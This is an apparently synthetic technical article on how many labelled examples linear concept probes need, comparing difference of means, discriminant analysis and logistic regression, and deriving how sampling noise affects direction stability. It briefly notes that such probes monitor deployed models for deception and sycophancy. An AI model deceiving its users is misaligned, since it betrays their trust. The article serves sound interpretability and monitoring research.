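# How many labelled examples a linear concept probe needs

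## What a concept direction is and what counts as enough labels

A linear concept probe is a simple classifier that detects one property of a text, such as rudeness or deception, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers fit the probe on examples that people or another model have labelled as showing the property or not. This gives them a direction in the space of those numbers. An operator can then monitor for the property by measuring how far a new text lies along the direction, or steer the model by adding the direction to its internal numbers while it writes. The number of labels needed depends on whether the operator wants to monitor or steer, and on whether the direction itself has to be accurate or only useful.

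### Activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probes open models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Because a text has many tokens, getting a single activation per text means picking one token's activation or combining several. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both the last token's activation, which can carry information about everything before it, and the average over all tokens. Some models exist only to turn a text into one vector, for search or comparison. Their output is called an embedding, and probes work on it in the same way.

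The idea that a concept might correspond to a direction in this space predates current language models. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman", so that vector served as a gender direction. The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and projecting a circle onto a line puts days from opposite arcs side by side. The weak version is hard to refute, but it gives little information about any particular concept, so researchers have to check each one individually.

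How a concept is defined can matter as much as the model. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as "my piece" or "your piece". More labels would probably have done little for the black-or-white probes, because the network's internal representation did not match that distinction.

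### From twenty messages to a score

Suppose a researcher wants a politeness probe and has ten polite and ten rude messages. Counting per class, n = 10. She runs each message through the model and keeps the last token's activation at one middle layer, which gives her twenty vectors with a label attached to each. The simplest recipe for a direction averages the ten polite vectors, averages the ten rude ones and subtracts the rude average from the polite average. This is the difference of means. (Other methods, such as logistic regression, arrive at a different direction from the same labels.)

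Suppose, for simplicity, that activations have only two dimensions, and that the average is (4, 1) for polite messages and (1, −3) for rude ones. Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the concept direction, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). To score a new message with activation (2, 1), we multiply the matching entries and add them, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A message at (1, −2) scores −1.0. The class averages score 3.2 and −1.8, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 0.7. The probe therefore classes the first message as polite and the second as rude. The sign of the vector is a convention, and reversing it gives a rudeness probe.

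The kind of message she labels matters too. If her polite messages happen to be long and her rude ones short, the difference of means will point partly toward length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that other factors that co-occur in the dataset may contaminate the direction even when the concept is linearly present. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating their examples in pairs that share a sentence template. In one pair for ambition, the first sentence has Jake aiming for a million followers this year, and the second has Sarah needing her followers to see something.

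Researchers fitted such classifiers before the practice had a settled name. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces perhaps the earliest cases to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. The word "probe" for a linear classifier on a layer comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted probes at many layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Their labels were mostly the image classes the networks had been trained on, so label scarcity was not yet much of an issue.

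*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for users to define their own concepts with examples. To define "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things, 30 of them in some experiments, and fits a linear classifier to separate these from random photographs. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, another name for a concept direction. Kim and colleagues used it to test whether nudging an activation toward "striped" raised the network's score for "zebra". Because any set of images produces a vector, even a random set, they refitted the classifier, typically 500 times, against fresh random photographs and kept only the concepts whose effect on the class stayed consistent.

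### Measuring ranking and agreement

A score is useful for detection if polite messages tend to get higher scores than rude ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three new polite messages score 3.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and three new rude ones score 0.9, −1.0 and −1.8. The polite message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Counting pairs this way is equivalent to an old statistical test, the Wilcoxon test. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits this equivalence to Hanley and McNeil in 1982.

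AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 10 to it would not change the AUROC. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.7, the probe misclassifies the polite message at 0.4 and the rude one at 0.9, so its accuracy on the six messages is only 67%.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. For unit vectors, it is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the researcher refits on twenty other messages and gets (0.8, 0.6), its cosine with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 between two refits is therefore far higher than chance would produce, but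 the two directions are still 60 degrees apart.

### Ranking, agreement and steering as separate tests

Somebody who asks whether ten labels per class are enough may mean any of three things.

- **Ranking.** The probe gives a high AUROC on held-out messages, meaning messages that the researcher used neither to fit the probe nor to choose its layer or settings.
- **Agreement.** Another ten polite and ten rude messages would yield nearly the same direction. The cosine between such independent fits, each on the same number of labels, is the direction stability.
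- **Steering.** Adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text makes the text politer.

Agreement matters most to people who want to interpret the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe a practitioner who repeats an analysis like the zebra-and-stripes one with new random photographs and gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. A score of 0.7 means that the concept mostly pushes toward the class, while 0.5 means that it has no consistent influence.

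Theory gives some reason to expect that a direction that passes one test will pass the others. Lee and colleagues describe a formulation by Park and co-workers whose parts correspond to the tests: all pairs that differ only in the concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. If every polite-and-rude pair differed by the same vector, the choice of pairs to label would hardly matter. Park and co-workers showed that a suitable choice of geometry unifies these parts. But their result covers only a model's last layer and applies to exact directions, whereas a researcher with twenty messages has an estimate.

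A direction can rank messages well even if it is a poor estimate of the ideal direction. Suppose that the polite and rude averages lie five standard deviations apart along the ideal direction, and that activations spread equally in every direction around them. A direction fitted on few labels might have a cosine of only 0.5 with the ideal one, because of noise from the particular messages used. The averages lie half as far apart along this fitted direction, at 2.5 standard deviations, but if the scores follow a bell curve the AUROC is still about 0.96. A second direction, fitted on fresh messages and equally far off but with unrelated noise, would have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first. Both would be good detectors, but anyone comparing them would conclude that they were barely related.

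Conversely, refits can agree closely but rank messages badly when the labels share a flaw. If every batch of polite messages comes from the same source and runs long, each refit will point toward length. The refits will then agree with each other but rank badly on messages where length and politeness are unrelated. Collecting more labels from that source will increase the agreement without improving the ranking.

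A direction that ranks examples well can still steer poorly, for a different reason that would remain even with unlimited labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction can predict a concept by using variation that merely correlates with it. Suppose polite and rude messages differ on average only in dimension 1, and message length adds the same random amount to dimensions 1 and 2. The best detector, (0.71, −0.71), subtracts dimension 2 from dimension 1 to cancel the effect of length. Adding this vector to an activation lowers dimension 2 as much as it raises dimension 1, although polite and rude messages have the same average in dimension 2. The difference of means, (1, 0), is more sensible to add, even though it detects politeness less well.

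The model also might not use the information at all. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because a probe can show that activations correlate with a property but not that the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

A rough direction may still steer the model. If its cosine with the ideal direction is 0.5, each unit added moves the activation 0.5 units along the ideal direction and about 0.87 units perpendicular to it. Adding twice as much gives the intended full unit of movement but also doubles the perpendicular movement. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the perpendicular movement affects the rest of the model's output, so Sadeghi and Becker compare steering directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

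### Why labels run short

These distinctions matter more because labels are scarce. Probes are now used in products as well as research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a Google team with adding them to production deployments of Gemini models. *Persona vectors* describes directions for traits such as sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and uses them to monitor and control a model's character at deployment. Probes are appealing partly because a linear probe on one layer takes very little compute to run. Developers can train one on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to Checkervarty (2026) in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. But labelled conversations are "scarce for exactly the concepts one most wants to monitor". Rude messages are easy to collect by the thousand, but real conversations in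 which a model deceives its user, or gives a reply that would injure somebody if followed, are rarer and often sensitive.

Positive examples are usually harder to get than negative ones. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used set of annotated images, has about 50 examples, while random images that can serve as negatives are very easy to find. For text, the standard solution is to have a language model write the examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated between 8,296 and 15,350 per concept and had a language model label them too. They first had to refine the labelling prompt until its accuracy passed 90% on at least 360 examples that people had labelled by hand.

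Finding a direction in 4,096 dimensions along which ten polite messages score exactly 1 and ten rude ones exactly −1 means solving twenty equations in 4,096 unknowns. Barring coincidences such as duplicate messages, infinitely many vectors satisfy them, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Alain and Bengio warned early that a probe with too many features can overfit in this way, which would make its readings meaningless. A perfect score on the messages used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned politeness. Since twenty labels leave so many candidate directions, which one is chosen largely depends on the fitting method.

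## How different fitting methods turn labelled examples into a direction

Researchers usually fit a concept direction by difference of means, linear discriminant analysis or logistic regression. The methods differ mainly in how much they estimate about the noise around the class averages, and a small set of labelled examples provides very little information about it.

### Difference of means

In symbols, the difference of means is

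w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and the negative examples. The labels only have to supply these two averages. An average exists for any number of examples, so the formula works even with one polite message and one rude one. Fewer labels make the result noisier but never undefined, and there are no settings to tune.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer this direction for steering. They consider pairs of activations, one from a wanted reply and one from an unwanted reply to the same prompt, and look for the single vector that, added to each unwanted activation, brings it closest to its partner. The vector that minimizes the average squared distance is the mean of the differences between partners, which for paired examples equals the difference of the averages. This result is about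 activations and doesn't show that the vector has the best effect on the text the model writes.

The weakness of the method is that it takes no account of how activations vary within a class. Take the earlier example in which message length disturbs two dimensions at once, and put numbers on it. Let c be +1 for a polite message and −1 for a rude one. Let e be the contribution of length, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let u be a little independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. The two coordinates of an activation are

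x₁ = c + e

x₂ = e + u.

The polite average is (1, 0) and the rude average is (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. The score of a message is then c + e. The class averages are 2 apart and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 2, so the separation d′, which is the ratio of the two, is 1. For scores that follow a bell curve, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.76.

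The better detector from the earlier example subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels length. The resulting score is c − u, and d′ rises to 4.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis finds such cancellations systematically. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. To fill in the entry for dimensions j and k, one takes each example's deviation from its own class average in both dimensions, multiplies the two deviations and averages the products. In the example, Σ has the rows (4, 4) and (4, 4.25), and its inverse has the rows (4.25, −4) and (−4, 4). Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (8.5, −8), or (0.73, −0.69) at unit length. The separation rises to √17, about 4.1, and the AUROC to 0.998. This direction lies 43 degrees away from the difference of means.

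No other direction achieves a larger d′. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) contains a short proof, which amounts to stretching the space until the noise is equally large in every direction. The best direction in the stretched space therefore runs straight from one class average to the other. Converting it back to the original space produces the factor Σ⁻¹.

Σ is hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With N labelled examples in total, the deviations from the two class averages span at most N − 2 dimensions, so twenty messages show variation in only 18. The estimated variance in the other 4,078 dimensions is zero, and the estimated matrix has no inverse because inverting it would mean dividing by these zeros.

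One could try to get round this by adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of Σ. Sadeghi and Becker show that as the constant shrinks to zero, the formula returns the part of the mean difference that lies outside the dimensions in which the training examples vary. Along that direction, all ten polite messages get one score and all ten rude ones get another. This makes the training d′ infinite, but new messages will vary along that direction.

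The covariance matrix first becomes invertible at 4,098 examples, but that is still too few for a usable estimate. Some of the estimated variances are far too small, and dividing by them magnifies the noise in the mean difference.

### Reading a concept and describing it

The discriminant direction in the example puts a weight of −8 on the second coordinate, where both classes average zero. Someone who read the weights as a description of how the model represents politeness would wrongly conclude that polite messages have low values on that coordinate.

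Haufe and colleagues analysed this problem for brain imaging in 2014. The direction that best reads a signal is generally different from the one that describes how the measurements move with it. To get from a reading direction w to a describing direction a, they multiply by the covariance of the data:

a = Σₕw, up to scale,

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, positive and negative together. Each entry of a is then the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, with equally many polite and rude messages, Σₕ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4.25). Multiplying it by (8.5, −8) gives (10.5, 0), which points along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds in general: with exact averages and covariances, the describing direction that belongs to the discriminant is always the difference of means.

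The same problem still comes up in neuroscience. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the transformation because a decoder can put weight on brain regions with no relevant signal to cancel noise they share with other regions.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept directions in *Navigating Neural Space*, calling a reading direction a "filter" and a describing direction a "pattern". A filter comes from predicting the label from the whole activation, which means fitting thousands of weights jointly. For a pattern, a separate one-variable regression predicts each coordinate of the activation from the label, so the pattern is well defined with very few examples. With two classes, the pattern is again the difference of means.

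They compared patterns and filters on image-recognition networks, using concepts they could add or remove. They added timestamps to some melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true concept direction than the filter, which came from a support vector machine, but the filter separated the classes better. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the true direction was itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. However, someone who wants to describe a concept would usually mean that difference by its direction.

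Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, make a similar argument about language models. In their hypothetical example, a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, while the difference of means recovers the truth direction. On LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying statements as true or false.

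### Cover's count and logistic regression

Logistic regression never computes a covariance matrix. It chooses a weight vector w and an intercept b by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and the sum runs over all N examples. The first term falls as examples move further onto the correct side of the boundary. The second is the L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small. The labels have to supply 4,097 numbers, far fewer than the covariance matrix requires. The fit can still learn to cancel shared noise, because doing so lowers the first term. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited labels and no penalty arrives at the discriminant direction.

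With few labels, many directions fit perfectly, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how far this extends. Cover counted the ways of labelling N points in d dimensions that a flat boundary can separate. If the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible k and the total is 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings. For example, three points in the plane have eight labellings, and each of the eight can be separated by a line. For four points, the formula gives 14 out of 16. If the four points form a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

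In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 messages. Above that number a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but it can still be very likely. With 8,000 messages labelled by coin toss, a linear boundary would still separate the two classes perfectly about 98% of the time. So the earlier warning about perfect training scores applies even to label sets much larger than most researchers have. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes that separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, but those probes averaged only 81% accuracy on new images.

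### Which separating direction logistic regression approaches

Suppose the training examples are separable and there is no penalty. Once w separates them, doubling w pushes every example further onto its correct side and lowers the loss. The loss has no minimum at any finite w, so the weights grow for as long as training continues, and only their direction can settle.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that unregularised logistic regression, trained by gradient descent on separable data, converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Their proof covers boundaries through the origin. When the weight vector has length 10, a correctly classified example at distance 1 from the boundary adds about e⁻¹⁰ to the loss, and one at distance 2 adds about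 e⁻²⁰, which is 22,000 times less, so nearly all further change in the weights comes from the closest examples. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) applies the result to data with far more dimensions than examples. Such data is nearly always separable, so the maximum-margin classifier is the normal outcome.

In the limit, the borderline messages alone determine the direction, so the result can depend heavily on a few odd examples. If the noise were equally large in all 4,096 dimensions, however, twenty messages would all lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, and the maximum-margin direction would nearly coincide with the difference of means. In real activations, the variance is spread less evenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations with 8,192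 entries, which means that a few directions contain most of the variance.

Soudry and colleagues found that the direction converges to the limit only logarithmically, which is so slow that the vector a researcher gets depends on when training stopped. When all weights start at zero, the classifier gives every example a probability of one half, so every example has equal weight in the first step of gradient descent. If the classes are balanced, that step points exactly along the difference of means. Im and Li warn that later steps can drift well away from this direction when examples are few.

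The penalty has a similar effect to stopping early. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that predicted probabilities stay near one half, and for balanced classes the probe's direction is again the difference of means. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. The value of λ therefore determines where the probe falls between these two directions. RAPTOR, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2026, adapts this penalty when fitting a probe.

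The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of a model's activations. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 lets the weights shrink by a factor of 1,000 without changing any score, and the penalty term falls by a factor of a million. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so the same λ is in effect at least 400,000 times weaker for the Gemma model.

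Differences in scale between a model's coordinates also turn the fitted direction. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues multiplied only the coordinate containing the concept by 1,000. Logistic regression gave that coordinate a correspondingly smaller weight, so its vector turned away from the concept. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread before fitting corrects this, and researchers can estimate the spreads from unlabelled text.

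The optimiser matters most when there is no penalty. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reaches a substantially different solution from plain stochastic gradient descent. Two researchers using different optimisers could therefore get different concept directions from the same loss and the same hundred labels. Any positive penalty gives the loss a single minimum, so every optimiser reaches the same solution if it runs to convergence.

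### Correcting for noise with fewer labels

Several methods keep part of the discriminant's advantage without estimating the full covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker use

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. The effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the within-class noise, which are perpendicular directions ordered from the most variance to the least. The formula divides the mean difference along each component by that component's variance plus λ. Along noisy components the division shrinks the mean difference a lot. Along quiet ones λ dominates, so an estimated variance of zero does no damage. A very large λ gives back the difference of means.

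In three language models and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, their probes ranked held-out texts best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Correcting for noise gave a large gain, but it needed a fair number of labels. For sentiment, they held out 1,000 of their 2,000 reviews, leaving up to 1,000 for fitting, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with ten labels per class. It does suggest a default value for λ, which would save the labels otherwise used to tune it.

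Another option is to shrink the covariance matrix toward its own diagonal. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) does this because small samples can leave the matrix without an inverse. It replaces the estimate S with βS + (1 − β)diag(S), where diag(S) keeps the variance of each dimension and sets all covariances to zero. In the politeness example, β = 0 would leave the direction at (1, 0), because it removes the covariance, the only term that captures the noise shared by the two coordinates. With β = 0.5, the direction becomes proportional to (4.25, −2) and the AUROC is 0.90, roughly midway between its values at β = 0 and β = 1.

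A third compromise is to correct for within-class covariance only in a reduced set of principal components. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They kept the top 200 components, computed the within-class covariance there and multiplied its inverse by the mean difference. The smaller covariance matrix has 20,100 distinct entries instead of about 2.7 million. They used the corrected direction only to measure accuracy, and used the plain difference of means to trace which of the model's internal computations produce a concept.

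Palit and colleagues justify the reduction by saying that the dimensions outnumber the training examples, but they also list 5,000 examples per class. With that many, the full covariance matrix would probably have been invertible, though its inverse might have been noisy. With ten labels per class, 200 components are still far too many. A covariance matrix in 200 dimensions needs at least 202 labelled examples to be invertible, and twenty examples support at most 18 components. Discarding components is also risky because the selection depends on variance, not on the concept. If politeness shows up mainly along a direction with little variance, the reduction removes it before the fit begins.

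Covariance describes mostly noise, so it can be estimated from unlabelled text, leaving the labels for the averages. If the class averages were exact and the text had the same mix of classes, using the unlabelled covariance Σₕ instead of Σ in the discriminant formula would give the same direction. With averages from ten labels it works less well, because Σₕ also contains the variation due to the concept. Its inverse therefore shrinks the true difference between the classes more than it shrinks the errors in the averages. The problem is smaller when the concept is rare in the unlabelled text.

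### What each method gives up

The table gives the smallest number of labelled examples, counting both classes together, for which each formula is defined in 4,096 dimensions. These are mathematical minimums, and a good probe needs more.

| Method | Minimum | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2 | Cancelling noise that several dimensions share |
| Full discriminant analysis | 4,098 | Any use on small label sets |
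| Discriminant analysis with λ added | 3 | Part of the cancellation, and λ needs choosing |
| Discriminant analysis in 200 components | 202 | Whatever the concept contributes outside those components |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 2 | A unique answer, if the examples are separable |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 2 | Independence from the scale of the activations |

Cancelling noise can also make a probe less accurate on data unlike its training data, and more labels from the same source do not fix this. Marks and Tegmark recommend the covariance correction only for new data that resemble the training data. Suppose the two coordinates in the politeness example are as noisy as before in a new set of messages, but their noise is no longer shared. Subtracting the second coordinate then adds noise instead of removing it. The AUROC of the discriminant falls from 0.998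 to 0.69, while that of the difference of means stays at 0.76.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found something similar in four language models. They fitted probes on 400 correct and 400 incorrect medical answers in textbook style, then tested them on other styles of writing. Averaged over those styles, the AUROC fell by 0.095 for logistic regression and by 0.075 for the difference of means. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference of means was better by 0.070. The more likely explanation is that logistic regression learned to cancel noise specific to textbook prose. They instead attribute the gap to the L2 penalty, which they think makes the probe rely too heavily on the textbook data, but this seems unlikely because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression toward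 the difference of means.

With ten labels per class, the difference of means is the sensible default, and logistic regression with a strong penalty will give nearly the same vector. With a few hundred labels, a regularised discriminant is worth trying if the new texts will resemble the labelled ones. If they won't, or if the purpose is to describe the concept, the difference of means is still safer, even with many labels.

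## How sampling noise in the labels moves the direction

An average of ten activations is rough, so ten other polite messages would have given a somewhat different direction. For the difference of means, we can use the spread of the activations, the distance between the classes and the number of labels to calculate how far the direction moves.

### The error in a difference of means

In a single dimension, let polite activations have variance v₊ and rude ones v₋. The average of n₊ polite activations then has variance v₊/n₊, and the average of n₋ rude ones has variance v₋/n₋. Subtracting one average from the other adds these two variances, because the samples are independent. Summing over all dimensions gives the total variance of the error:

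tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋.

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here are the variances of the individual dimensions. The error is the gap between the estimated difference and δ, the difference that unlimited labels would give. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also derives the full covariance matrix of the estimate, Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋, which gives the error along any direction.

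The result requires independent examples, so ten paraphrases of one rude sentence count for little more than one labelled example. The examples don't have to be normally distributed.

With n labels in each class, the error is easiest to judge relative to δ. The noise ratio is

ρ = (tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋)) / ‖δ‖²,

and the squared length of the error is on average ρ/n times the squared length of δ. When n equals ρ, the error is about as long as the true difference.

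Matched pairs lower the noise ratio. If a polite and a rude message share a sentence template, some of the variation between templates affects both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For pairs, ρ is the total variance of the difference within a pair, divided by ‖δ‖². If partners have a correlation of 0.8 in every dimension, ρ is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated examples, so a fifth as many labels give the same accuracy.

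### From the error to a cosine

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the error is usually perpendicular to δ. Ignoring the small part that lies along δ, the estimate is the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are δ and the error. Its cosine with the true direction is therefore about

1/√(1 + ρ/n).

Two directions fitted on independent sets of labels have δ in common, while their errors are unrelated and nearly perpendicular to each other. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖δ‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖δ‖²(1 + ρ/n). The cosine between the refits is therefore about

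1/(1 + ρ/n),

the square of the cosine with the true direction. To reach a cosine of c with the true direction, a researcher needs

n = ρc²/(1 − c²)

labels per class.

If the noise has a variance of 1 in each of the 4,096 activation dimensions and the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the two traces add up to 8,192 and the squared distance is 16, so ρ = 8,192/16 = 512. The table shows the formulas' results for this case.

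| Labels per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two refits | Length of the estimate relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| 171 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 2,180 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.1 |

Raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nearly 13 times as many labels. With ten labels per class, the directions from two refits are hardly more aligned than two random vectors.

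The approximation gets worse when the classes overlap heavily. The error along δ, as a fraction of δ's length, has a standard deviation of √(2/n)/d′. With n = 10 labels per class, this is 11% at a separation of d′ = 4 but 45% at d′ = 1. At d′ = 1, about one fit in eighty would point away from the concept.

### Why real activations can need fewer labels

Equal noise in every dimension is a demanding case. Suppose that both classes have the covariance Σ, and let v be the variance within a class along δ. The squared distance between the averages is then d′²v, so

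ρ = (2/d′²) × tr(Σ)/v.

The last factor is 4,096 in the example above. If the variance were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions and δ lay within them, the factor would be 100 and ρ would be 12.5. About 4 labels per class would then give a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, and about 53 would give 0.9.

Real activations do concentrate their variance. One way to quantify this is the participation ratio, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) defines as

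(Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If k components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. It falls as the variances become less equal. Twenty labelled messages are too few to measure it, but unlabelled text will do. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses a related measure based on entropy and reports low-rank structure in the outputs of attention, one of the components that make up a layer. The effective dimensionality below 100 mentioned earlier suggests the same for activations as a whole.

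Concentrating the noise in a few dimensions helps only if the concept lies in those dimensions. Suppose 100 dimensions have variance 1 and politeness lies along another dimension with variance 0.01. At a separation of 4, the class averages are only 0.4 apart, and ρ is about 200/0.16 = 1,250. The difference of means would need more than twice as many labels as with equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions. A regularised discriminant could do better here.

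Concentrated variance also makes it harder to predict how closely two refits will agree. The cosine between two unrelated errors is typically about one over the square root of the participation ratio, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and 0.1 for 100. With very few labels, two refits may therefore have a cosine of 0.1 by chance.

Different concepts have different noise ratios, which would explain why *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for 36 datasets settle at notably different rates.

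### Estimating the noise ratio from a small sample

In practice δ is unknown, so the researcher has to estimate ρ from the labels she has. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* uses a signal-to-noise ratio that amounts to 1/ρ for unpaired examples. This ratio is the squared length of the estimated difference divided by the sum of the two traces. In a synthetic test where the true direction was known, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. We would expect a strong correlation, since for a given n the cosine depends only on ρ.

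With few labels, however, the estimated ratio is too low, because the estimated difference includes the error and its squared length is on average 1 + ρ/n times the true value. In the case with ρ = 512, ten labels per class would give an estimated noise ratio of about 10 and an estimated cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, when the actual cosine is 0.14.

Subtracting the estimated error variance from the squared length removes this bias, but the corrected estimate still varies a lot. In that case, where the true squared distance is 16, the estimate would typically be off by about 19 with ten labels per class and by about 4 with fifty. So ten labels per class are too few even to tell how unreliable the direction is.

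The inflated length shows up in practice. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations in Llama 3.1 8B shrank as they added examples. They describe this as consistent with regression to the mean, and the noise formula also predicts it. A long difference vector from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of a strong concept.

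### What extra negatives buy

If both classes have covariance Σ, the error variance is tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Negatives are easy to collect by the thousand, but adding more reduces only the 1/n₋ term. With ten positives, the gains are as follows:

| Negatives | Error variance, relative to ten negatives | Balanced set with the same error, per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 20 | 75% | 13 |
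| 50 | 60% | 17 |
| 100 | 55% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 20 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 20 |

Unlimited negatives thus improve the direction as much as ten more positives and ten more negatives. With ρ = 512, they would raise the cosine with the true direction from 0.14 to only 0.19. Most of the gain comes from the first 50 negatives.

The limit of one half comes from assuming equal covariances. Random photographs probably vary more than photographs of striped things. If the total variance of the random photographs were three times that of the striped ones, unlimited negatives would remove three quarters of the error variance of a balanced set, leaving the noise from the positives.

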